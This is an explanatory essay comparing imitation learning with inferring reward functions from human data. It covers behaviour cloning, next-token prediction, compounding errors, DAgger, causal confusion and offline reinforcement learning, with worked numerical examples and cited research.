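# Imitation Learning versus Learning Reward Functions from Human Data

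## Two ways to learn from human behaviour

A machine can learn from a record of human behaviour by copying what people did, or by working out what they were trying to achieve and then pursuing that. Copying is usually called imitation learning, and working out the aim is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

Suppose a company has equipped several thousand cars to record, ten times a second, the view through the windscreen, the car's speed, and the positions of the steering wheel and pedals. The company can train a program to predict what the driver did from the view and the speed, then use those predictions to control a car. Or it can try to infer what the drivers cared about, such as how many minutes they would give up to avoid a busy road, or how close to a cyclist they were willing to pass. Once those preferences are expressed as numbers, a computer can search for driving that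 satisfies them, even on roads that were never recorded.

In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast using a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A copying robot might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but can fail at one the person it copies never visited. A robot that infers preferences might learn to favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which it can look for anywhere. The example understates copying a little, because a program that responds to an intersection's appearance rather than its identity can cope with many it has never seen.

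### Situations, actions and rewards

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations (called "states"), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent (whatever is acting) has chosen an action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For driving, the state therefore has to include the car's speed, since a single photograph does not determine where the car will be a moment later.

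A policy is a rule for acting. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in the task: at ten decisions a second, a half-hour drive has a horizon of 18,000. One complete run looks like this:

s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H

The policy chooses only the actions in this chain. The situations come from the road and the other drivers, but they also depend on the agent's earlier actions, so small mistakes can compound.

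A reward function, r(s, a), assigns a number to each action in each situation. The total reward of a run is the sum of those numbers over all H steps. Many textbooks, including Gammelli and colleagues', also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that a reward counts for more the sooner it arrives. A reward function only scores actions, so somebody still has to find the ones that score well, whereas a policy gives the action directly.

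### Copying: behaviour cloning and next-word prediction

Behaviour cloning is the plainest kind of imitation. It treats the archive as a long list of questions with answers. Each situation is a question, and the action of the demonstrator (the person whose behaviour the archive records) is the answer. Ordinary supervised learning then adjusts a model until its predictions fit the answers as well as possible. The quantity to minimise, the "loss", is

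L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s), summed over every recorded pair (s, a).

Each term is close to zero when the policy gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The formula is the same for every task. *LM-GRASP* (2026) uses it, with an average instead of a sum, to train a language model to order jobs well, although the demonstrator there is a search program, not a person.

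The loss favours a policy that takes each action as often as people did in the same situation. Suppose the archive contains ten moments when a traffic light has just turned yellow at a certain distance, all with identical inputs to the model. Seven drivers braked and three drove on. With natural logarithms, a policy that brakes half the time has a loss of 6.93 on these ten moments, and one that brakes nine times in ten has a loss of 7.65. The loss is lowest, at 6.11, when the policy brakes with probability 0.7, the recorded frequency. A policy that always brakes has an infinite loss because it assigns zero probability to driving on, which three drivers did.

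This sum does not depend on which drivers were right, so if driving on was a mistake, the best-scoring policy makes that mistake three times in ten. After training, an engineer can set the system to always take the most likely action, but that helps only where most of the drivers chose well.

Training a language model on human text has the same form. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the loss as the average of −log π(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the tokens of a text, which is the formula above in different notation, divided by the text's length. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. If someone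 wrote "please close the window", and the model gives "window" a probability of 0.2 after the first three words, that word adds about 1.6 to the loss. At a probability of 0.8 it would add about 0.2. A text of a thousand tokens holds a thousand recorded choices, and collecting them requires no cameras. The largest uses of imitation learning so far are therefore probably in language models rather than in robots or cars.

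Text is unusual because the result of each action is known in advance, whereas the result of a driver's action also depends on ice, brakes and other people. As Rohatgi and colleagues set the problem up, the next situation is the old text with the new token on the end.

### Pursuing a reward, and inferring one

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a reward function and needs no demonstrations. Its aim is the policy with the highest expected total reward:

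maximise E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ],

where E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy might produce. The agent usually gets there by trial and error. It acts, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to high totals. Since the formula does not refer to anything people did, the agent may arrive at behaviour that no person has shown, for better or worse.

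Gammelli and colleagues point out that trial and error can be expensive, or dangerous when the agent is a robot working near people, and that an agent may exploit a badly designed reward in ways its designer never intended. Writing a good reward is also hard. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a person knows roughly what matters but would struggle to specify the trade-offs. Jordan Alexander made the same point in *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject in The Gradient, noting that a hand-written reward for driving would need an exact figure for how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

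Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy. Suppose a commuter loses one point for each minute of travel and an unknown further w points for each minute in heavy traffic. Route A takes 20 minutes on clear roads, for a total of −20. Route B takes 15 minutes, six of them in heavy traffic, for −15 − 6w. The commuter takes A. If she picks the route with the higher total, then −20 > −15 − 6w, so w must be more than 5/6.

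One observed choice has put a limit on w, and more choices would narrow its range. We can also use this limit to predict whether the commuter would take a road she has never driven. Route C takes only 12 minutes, all of them in heavy traffic, so its total is −12 − 12w. Since w is above 5/6, that total is less than −22, and she should still prefer A, which we could not have predicted from a count of her past turns.

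However, this inference assumes that the commuter cares only about time and traffic, and that she correctly picks the route that suits her better. If she took A because she had never heard of B, the calculation would still give a definite answer about w, but that answer would be unrelated to her preferences.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can replace a hand-written reward with one learned from human data. Turning that reward into behaviour still requires reinforcement learning or some other search for a high-scoring policy.

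### Demonstrations and comparisons

The driving archive consists of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions people took in them. Some archives leave out the actions. A camera on a bridge, for example, records where the cars went but not how the drivers used the pedals, so a learner has to work out the actions as well. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) call this "implicit imitation" in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*.

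Comparisons are a different kind of human data, in which a person looks at two outcomes, such as two recorded drives or two chatbot answers, and marks the better one. The judgement gives information about the reward, because the preferred outcome ought to have the higher total, but by itself it contains no action for a policy to copy. With enough judgements, developers can fit a reward model, a learned function that stands in for the unknown reward, and use it to train a policy. Chatbot developers routinely use this method, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

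Comparisons are most useful for tasks that people can judge but not perform. The Gradient gives the example of a simulated body learning to run. Almost anyone can see whether it is running properly, even though almost nobody could write out the control signals to make it run. But each comparison provides at most one bit of information, while the half-hour drive supplied 18,000 recorded actions, though many were nearly identical to the action before.

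A system can depend heavily on human data without imitating anyone. There are also mixed cases, such as the methods Gammelli and colleagues describe, which rank demonstrations by their total reward and clone only the best.

These differences can be easy to miss because many authors count IRL as a kind of imitation learning. Gammelli and colleagues call behaviour cloning and IRL the two primary approaches to imitation learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list IRL as one of its main categories, and distinguish learning how an expert solves a task from learning why the expert acts that way. They also note that "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" are names for the same general framework. Here, "imitation" means only learning a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. Using the word for IRL as well would make it hard to say whether imitation can outperform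 the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that an imitator is not in general meant to do so, but that a policy trained on an inferred reward may.

### Early history

Accounts of learning to drive by imitation often begin with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* reports training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. Training the network on a person's driving was still only a plan. The network drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Another group at the university had recently driven the same course twice as fast with conventional image processing, but such methods had taken many months of tuning to reach that level, while the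 network had trained in half an hour.

Two years later, Pomerleau carried out the plan in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The input was now the latest camera image, 30 by 32 pixels, and the target was the human driver's current steering direction. After training on about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road that were not in the training data. Because a good driver stays in the middle of the road and so never demonstrates how to return to it, Pomerleau added shifted and rotated copies of every image, with the steering corrected to match.

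Pomerleau's network learned to drive well in one direction on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. When it drove the other way, it swerved from side to side. Pomerleau examined its internal units and found that it had been steering largely by the ditch, which was now on the left. The network had fitted the driver's steering without learning that the goal was to stay on the road.

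The idea of inferring the reward function behind behaviour came to machine learning at the end of the 1990s. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Part of his motive was scientific, since people and animals have no visible reward function and anyone who wants to model them as reward-seekers has to infer one. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of the three require complete knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, while the third needs only a finite set of recorded runs, which is all that real data can provide. The paper also noted that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, which remains a difficulty in the field.

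Ng and Russell called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If they are right, a company that uses its archive of driving data only to copy drivers is missing the most valuable information in it. The success of language models suggests a different view, since next-word prediction has achieved a great deal without any reward function.

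Three questions follow. Does enough human data make reinforcement learning unnecessary, on the grounds that someone in a large enough archive has already handled nearly every situation sensibly? How well does copying work in situations like the recorded ones, where it should work best, and does it work as well over 18,000 steps as over one? Is an inferred reward more fundamental than the behaviour it explains? "Fundamental" could mean that the reward is shorter to write down, is easier to learn, still applies when circumstances change, or is closer to what the person wanted. A reward might well have some of these properties and lack others.

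## What imitation gives in situations like those in the data

A policy can copy drivers almost perfectly on recorded roads and still drive badly on the same roads, because once it has control, its steering determines which situations come next. When a program labels photographs, its answers don't affect which photograph comes next, so its error rate on held-out photographs is a good guide to its error rate in use. Researchers call a difference between the situations in the training data and those a learner meets when it acts "distribution shift". A cloned policy can cause this shift by itself, even if the roads and weather stay the same.

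"Situations like those in the data" must therefore mean that the learner's actions keep it among situations the demonstrator visited, and that the learner observes whatever the demonstrator's choices depended on. If a driver pulled over because she heard a siren, but the data has no sound, two moments can look identical in the data and still require different actions.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, put a number on the first of these conditions. For each situation s, divide the share of time the learner spends there by the share the demonstrator spent there. The condition holds if some finite number C is at least as large as every one of these ratios:

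P_learner(s) / P_demonstrator(s) ≤ C for every s.

Suppose drivers spend one moment in a thousand close to the kerb, while the cloned policy spends one in twenty there, a ratio of 50. If the policy is always wrong near the kerb and right everywhere else, its error rate is 0.1% on the archive and 5% on the road. If drivers never go near the kerb but the policy does, the ratio is infinite, and the error rate on the archive doesn't show how the policy will behave there.

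### How small errors compound

A policy that errs in 1% of the demonstrator's situations should make 100 × 0.01 = 1 error on average in a 100-step task, if something corrects each error at once so that the next step starts from a familiar situation.

Now suppose that an error takes the policy somewhere the demonstrator never went, and that it never finds its way back. Step t then goes right only if all of the first t steps went right, which has probability 0.99^t. The expected number of wrong steps is

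(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37.

With an error rate of 0.1%, the expected number of wrong steps is about 4.9 without recovery and 0.1 with it. Better training therefore helps, but being unable to recover still greatly increases the number of wrong steps. For small error rates ε, the expected number without recovery is close to εH²/2, where H is the horizon, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples it. On the half-hour drive with 18,000 steps, even an error rate of one in a million gives an average of about 161 wrong steps without recovery, against 0.018 with immediate correction. Without recovery, most drives would have no wrong steps, but about one in 56 would go wrong at some point and stay wrong.

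Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general version of this result in 2010. It is easiest to state with costs instead of rewards. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's error rate in the demonstrator's situations. Then, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) put it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*,

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + H²ε.

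If a demonstrator always acts the same way in a given situation, the policy and the demonstrator face the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in H steps is at most Hε, the sum of the chances at each step. A disagreement can add at most 1 to the cost of each step, so at most H in all. The expected added cost is therefore at most H²ε. In the 100-step task with an error rate of 0.1%, this bound is 10. That is about twice the figure of 4.9 because the bound treats every error as if it affected all 100 steps, while an error halfway through affects only the remaining half.

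Nobody can improve this bound without further assumptions, since Ross and Bagnell also found a task in which the extra cost grows as H²ε. But that is the worst case, and in many real tasks mistakes add less cost. For example, a car that has drifted a little to the left is often in a situation that some driver in the data has also been in.

### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

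Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect data in the situations the learner gets itself into. They called the method DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works like this:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's own runs.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and return to step 2.

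After the last round, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation. With enough rounds (roughly in proportion to uH), the best policy's extra cost is at most uHε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The bound now has a factor of H, the horizon, instead of H². With u = 1, H = 100 and ε = 1%, the main term is 1, the same as when something corrected every error immediately.

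This guarantee has two limits. First, the error rate ε now refers to the situations that the learners reached during training, which may be harder to learn than the demonstrator's. Second, u depends on the task. A driver who takes over a car that has drifted half a metre soon returns it to its lane, so u is small. If one wrong action sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic again. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the demonstrator. It outperformed the earlier methods on both.

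But DAgger is demanding for the expert. At ten decisions a second, the expert has to label 36,000 decisions with the right action for each hour the learner drives. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) points out that many of these decisions concern situations no good driver would be in. Experts who have to give steering commands without controlling the car also tend to respond late and then overcorrect. In the paper's method, the expert watches and takes over only when necessary. A takeover is treated as a sign that the car was in a bad state, and no takeover as a sign that its state was good enough. In a driving task, the learner learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control. It therefore learned partly from the expert's judgement of how well it was doing, which is closer to information about a reward than to a demonstration.

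A simulator can sometimes take the place of the questions. Spencer and colleagues (2021) describe a "Goldilocks" range of tasks, in which no available policy matches the demonstrator exactly, but the demonstrator visited every situation the learner will reach, if only rarely. Plain behaviour cloning can then do worse than the demonstrator by up to HCuε. With a simulator, engineers can see where the learner goes and give more weight to recordings from those places, which reduces the gap to the order of Hε. This does not work if C is infinite, because there are no recordings to reweight.

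### Counting runs instead of steps

The quadratic bound gave behaviour cloning a poor reputation for long tasks. Yet language models choose thousands of tokens in a row after training on recordings alone, and they do not usually collapse after the first odd word. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, offer part of an explanation. They studied behaviour cloning with its usual loss, the log loss, and proved that for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation,

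J(demonstrator) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

J is the expected total reward, R is the largest total reward possible in a run, n is the number of recorded runs, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the horizon does not appear in it.

Suppose there are a million candidates, R is 1, and δ is 0.05. The clone then falls short of the demonstrator by at most 0.14 with 1,000 recorded runs, and by at most 0.014 with 10,000. These bounds are the same whether a run has 50 steps or 18,000.

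This is consistent with the calculation that gave 37 wrong steps, because that calculation held the error rate per step fixed, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of recorded runs fixed. A policy with an independent 1% chance of error at each step would reproduce a whole 100-step recording with probability 0.37, and ten such recordings with a probability of about 1 in 23,000. Ten recordings are therefore almost always enough to rule out a single policy of that kind, and fewer are needed if the recordings are longer. More recordings are needed when there are more candidate policies, which is why |Π| is in the formula. A policy that fits all the recordings from beginning to end probably has a low chance of departing from the demonstrator anywhere in a new run.

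The proof uses the probability that the two policies disagree at least once in a run. They face the same situations until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever policy is in control. The calculation therefore does not need to account for distribution shift. The imitator earns what the demonstrator would have earned in a run without disagreement, and loses at most R in any other run.

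If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals H and the shortfall grows in proportion to H. DAgger achieves the same rate when errors are recoverable. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, even one that can question the demonstrator, can do better for every set of candidate policies.

The theorem assumes that one of the candidates is the demonstrator's own policy. A large neural network can represent many policies, but nobody knows whether a particular driver's is among them. If even the best candidate errs at some rate per step, a factor of H can return, depending on how one measures the misfit. The policy must also use the same learned parameters at every step, as a language model does. If it had a separate rule for each of the H steps, log |Π| would grow in proportion to H, and the quadratic growth would return if there were a reward at every step.

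Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d, a simulated figure has to walk to the right, and in BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots down enemies. In both, the demonstrator was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average stayed the same at every horizon. In Walker2d, the clone's shortfall hardly depended on the horizon. In BeamRider, it shrank slightly as runs grew longer, perhaps because longer runs contain more recorded actions.

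Imitation did worse at longer horizons on two other tasks. When a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, its shortfall grew with the horizon. The researchers think this is because longer sequences need a more complicated policy, and the size of the demonstrator network's weights did grow with the length. Performance on a simple car-steering task also fell slightly with the horizon.

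These experiments support the theorem where its assumptions hold. The clone had the same architecture as the demonstrator, so a perfect copy was always possible, which can't be guaranteed when the demonstrator is human. Spencer and colleagues had already complained in 2021 that common imitation benchmarks are too easy for this reason, and that plain behaviour cloning gets excellent results on them.

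People also differ from the demonstrators in these tests because they are inconsistent, as the drivers at the yellow light were. When the demonstrator's choices are random, one disagreement no longer rules out a candidate policy, and the learner has to estimate frequencies. From ten moments at that light, a true braking frequency of 0.7 comes with a standard error of about 0.14, and shrinking that tenfold takes a hundred times as many moments. In the same way, the main term in Foster and colleagues' bound changes from 1/n to

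√(σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / n),

where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the total reward. If braking and driving on are equally good, that choice adds nothing to σ². If one of them is dangerous, it adds a lot.

Even so, σ cannot exceed R, so when R is fixed there is no penalty for a long horizon. With a reward at every step, however, keeping the shortfall below a fixed amount can take runs in proportion to H², compared with H for a consistent demonstrator. Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can question the demonstrator. The requirement falls back to H if no single action can change the final total by more than a fixed amount. An archive pooled from thousands of drivers is likely to look random to a learner, so the results for random demonstrators are probably more relevant to human data.

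Asking the demonstrator questions can still help for other reasons. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's opening move follows a very complicated rule, but the right response to any opening is simple. A learner with only recordings must master the complicated rule, while one that can ask questions can play a poor opening and learn to correct it. Foster and colleagues admit that the example is contrived.

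### When actions are continuous

Foster and colleagues' proof counts disagreements, which makes sense for words or the buttons on a game controller. But with continuous actions such as steering angles, the clone disagrees with the driver at practically every step, if only because it turns the wheel by 3.2001 degrees instead of 3.2. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a smooth function from n exact examples with an average error of about 1/n, and still have probability 1 of missing the exact value at a new point. The probability of at least one disagreement in a run is then 1, so the bound doesn't rule out even the largest possible loss.

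With continuous actions, it matters whether small errors stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they can grow, even in systems that seem safe. In the systems they consider, the demonstrator is smooth and consistent, and the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, both under the demonstrator's control and with the controls left alone. Their result covers clones whose average action changes smoothly with the situation and whose randomness, if any, is the same everywhere. On some tasks of this kind, every such clone has an error in use over H steps of at least a constant times 1.05^H times the error achievable on the training data, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

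A one-dimensional example, adapted from one in their paper, shows how this can happen. Let x be the distance from the demonstrator's path. Left alone, each step multiplies x by 1.1 in one type of vehicle and by −1.1 in another, and the learner adds a correction u:

x_new = ±1.1x + u.

The demonstrator never leaves the path, so x is zero in every recording, and the recordings from the two vehicles are identical. Near the path, a smooth policy responds to a small deviation with roughly u = kx for some number k. With k = −1.1, the deviation vanishes in the first vehicle but grows by a factor of 2.2 per step in the second. With k = 0, it grows by a factor of 1.1 per step in both, and any other k makes it grow faster in one of them. At a factor of 1.1 per step, a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 73 steps.

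Deviations in this toy example grow on their own. In the systems of the main theorem, they would fade if the learner did nothing, but a learner that did nothing would imitate the demonstrator poorly. A smooth policy that fits the demonstrator where there are data also responds in some way to deviations where there are no data. Any such response destabilises one of two systems that cannot be distinguished from the data.

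The theorem applies to any method that returns a simple policy without further interaction with the environment, including inverse reinforcement learning and methods that are given the true reward. The learner here does not know how the vehicle responds off the demonstrator's path, and could not work this out even from a perfect understanding of what the demonstrator wanted. If it did know, it could restrict itself to policies that keep the vehicle stable.

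Richer policies can avoid this particular problem. In the toy example, a policy that alternates between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x returns either type of vehicle to the path within two steps, because one of the two corrections is right for each type. Some popular robotics methods may benefit from similar effects. With action chunking, a robot commits to several actions at once and does not react to its own deviations in between, so a stable system has time to damp them. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can vary their randomness from one situation to another.

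Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their hard system and found that plain behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. Diffusion policies did better, and adding action chunking improved them further. As the plain behaviour-cloning policy trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell but its error in use rose, which shows that a falling validation loss can be misleading. In the long run, random controls did better than all the learned policies. The researchers designed the system to be hard, so the experiment does not show how often real robots face such conditions.

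More varied data can also prevent the problem. If the demonstrator can recover from disturbances and the recordings spread smoothly over the surrounding situations, even simple behaviour cloning has an error in use that is at most a multiple of its training error, plus a small term for situations near the edge of the data. That multiple grows only in proportion to H. Adding a little noise to the demonstrator's controls may spread the data enough. Pomerleau's shifted and rotated camera images served the same purpose.

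Neither remedy always works. If the system is unstable when left alone and has enough dimensions, the error can grow as 2^H, and no policy learned only from recordings can avoid this, however complicated it is. The learner needs something more, such as knowledge of the system, the chance to question the demonstrator, or practice.

### The brake light

Besides leaving the recorded situations, the learner can also misjudge which situations are alike. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving policies that differ only in their input images. One policy's images show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other's are the same, but with the dashboard covered. Both policies fit the recordings well, but only the one with less information drives well, because the other has learned to brake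 when the brake light is on.

Training would favour this mistake because it causes few errors on the recorded data. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. At ten frames a second, a minute has 600 frames, and the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two of them, when braking starts and when it ends, which is an error rate of 0.33%. A policy that responds to pedestrians but starts and stops braking two frames late is wrong in four frames, so it gets a worse score. On the road, this second policy brakes slightly late, while a car that follows the light never starts to brake.

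De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the learner's input. Clones given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the performance of clones without it, or never matched it. In Pong, the clone with the extra information had lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored lower in play. They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than one without it, but drove about half as far, with nearly twice as many collisions and more than twice as many interventions.

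Their remedy is to train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, and then find out which subset to use. The learner can ask the demonstrator about situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or it can try out the subsets in trial runs and compare the total rewards. In the two control tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. Trial runs also worked in the Atari games, although asking the demonstrator did not. But trial runs need a reward signal, so the learner no longer relies on imitation alone.

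Spencer and colleagues argued in 2021 that this should not be called "causal confusion", because nothing is hidden in these experiments. The pedestrian and the light are both in the picture, so behaviour cloning would find the right rule if it had a flexible enough model and unlimited data covering every kind of situation. They attribute the failure to ordinary distribution shift, made worse because the learner's action feeds back into its next input. They accept that if a cause were truly hidden, no amount of data would help.

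The disagreement affects what an engineer should do. In the example above, the frames that distinguish a pedestrian from a brake light are those where braking starts or stops, two in every 600. An engineer can collect more of these frames in a larger archive or give them extra weight in a smaller one, but neither guarantees success in practice. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), this family of problems is still "a standing hazard" of imitation learning. Its examples include driving policies that stay stopped because a stopped car usually stays stopped, and robots that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each problem has so far needed its own fix, unless engineers can keep asking the demonstrator, as DAgger does.

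### When the demonstrator knew more

If the camera did not show the pedestrian, the learner would face a harder problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light, so the learner can see the light but not the hazard.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) reduces the problem to a choice between two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. Someone tells the demonstrator where the prize is, so the demonstrator always opens that box. The recordings show which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not the tip. The demonstrator opens box 1 in half of the recordings and box 2 in the other half, and finds the prize every time.

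A perfect imitator of these recordings opens each box half the time, so it finds the prize in half of its attempts, whereas the demonstrator always found it. More recordings would not change this, because the learner cannot tell apart the two kinds of situation that the demonstrator could.

The imitator also draws a false conclusion from its own choice. In the recordings, opening box 1 is proof that the prize is in box 1. By Bayes' rule, with "1" for "the prize is in box 1",

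P(1 | box 1 opened) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

Predicting a prize with certainty is correct when the demonstrator opens the box. When the imitator has picked box 1 at random, the probability of a prize is still ½, but a model that treats its own action like a recorded one will predict a prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In a longer task, the model would then choose its next actions as though it had received the tip.

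Their solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which means that an action carries no information about whatever came before it. The imitator picks box 1 with the same probability wherever the prize is, say ½, so the calculation becomes

P(1 | imitator opens box 1) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The model can still learn from what happens next. If a frog jumps out, the prize must be in the other box. Ortega and colleagues show that, under broad conditions, an imitator that reasons this way comes to match the demonstrator over repeated attempts. But a model cannot work out from the recordings alone which of its inputs were hidden causes. Training it to handle its own actions properly requires a demonstrator who has the missing information and can correct the model. The problem also largely disappears when the observations reveal the hidden fact, for example if the frog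 croaks.

Language models can make the same mistake. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that cannot identify who wrote a research paper and outputs a guess, "Maxwell". The people who wrote its training text usually had some reason for the names they gave, so in that text a name is good evidence about the author. The guess then becomes part of the model's input, and the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author.

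The hidden fact can also be the identity of the demonstrator. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose the recordings come from players who pick at random, and a model chooses its moves by predicting what a winner would have done. One random player in eight wins with three diamonds, and one in four wins after starting with a heart. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so the model opens with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it is the better move. After a diamond, the model would always pick two more and win, but its first move reflects how often the players in the data failed to do so.

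More recordings of the same players would not help, because the model's predictions about them are already correct. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own games removes both kinds of error in the long run, and they confirm the improvement with small neural networks in simple games. In the card game, the probability of opening with a diamond rises from a third to a half after one round of retraining, then to two thirds, then to four fifths, and approaches 1 with further rounds.

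## Does enough human data make reinforcement learning unnecessary?

The model in the card game needed several rounds of new games to learn to open with a diamond. But the original recordings already contained enough information to work this out, because they showed that three diamonds always won. A program that worked backwards from the results would have chosen diamonds without playing any new games.

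"Reinforcement learning is unnecessary" can mean either that nobody has to supply a reward or that the learner does not have to practise by trial and error. The main methods differ on both points.

| Method | Does someone have to supply a reward? | Does the learner practise? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | No | No |
| Offline RL | Yes, with the recordings | No |
| IRL followed by RL | No, the learner infers it | Usually, in the world or in a simulator |
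| Online RL | Yes | Yes |

DAgger does not fit neatly into this table. Its learner acts and makes mistakes, but it gets corrections from the demonstrator instead of a reward.

### Learning from recordings that include rewards

Offline RL is reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recordings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as learning from data collected once, without interacting with the world until training is over. Each record contains a situation, an action, the reward that followed, and the next situation, so the driving company would have to score its archive, perhaps by deducting points for lost time and near misses. Offline RL is attractive because large archives often exist already, so nobody has to pay for practice or take the risks involved.

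Suppose two drivers travel from the same depot to the same warehouse over the same bridge. One takes 10 minutes to reach the bridge and another 20 to reach the warehouse. The other takes 20 minutes and then 10. A clone of these drivers chooses between their two routes at random on each side of the bridge, so its trips take 20, 30, 30 or 40 minutes, which averages 30. Cloning only the better trip would not help, because both took 30 minutes. Offline RL first finds the fastest route from the bridge to the warehouse, which takes 10 minutes, and then the fastest route to the bridge, which also takes 10. Together they make a 20-minute trip that neither driver made. Researchers call combining parts of different trips in this way "stitching".

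When the result of each action is certain, the calculation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′,

where s′ is the next situation and Q(s, a) is the highest total reward the learner can still get after taking action a in situation s. Taking the largest value is risky when the values are estimates, because it favours actions that the learner has overestimated. In online RL, the learner tries such an action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. An offline learner can't do this. If it wrongly estimates that a track nobody has driven leads to the bridge in two minutes, it will send the car down the track. Some offline methods therefore subtract a penalty from actions that are rare in the data, and others keep the policy close to what the demonstrators did.

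Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches on paper and in experiments. For tasks where the total reward of a run is at most 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the clone's shortfall from the best possible policy by

(C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N.

Here |S| is the number of possible situations and N is the number of recorded steps. C* measures how well the data cover the best policy's actions, and it equals 1 if the demonstrators act perfectly. More driving data shrinks only the second term, because the first comes from the demonstrators' failings. In the corresponding bound for offline RL, every term falls towards zero as N grows, as long as C* is finite.

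If the demonstrators are perfect, no method can do better than cloning in the worst case. But Kumar and colleagues argue that rewards can help even with nearly perfect demonstrations if only a few situations are critical. For example, a robot crossing a wide room can take many paths to a narrow doorway. The robot can learn from rewards that the choice of path hardly matters, while cloning trains it to copy the demonstrator's exact path.

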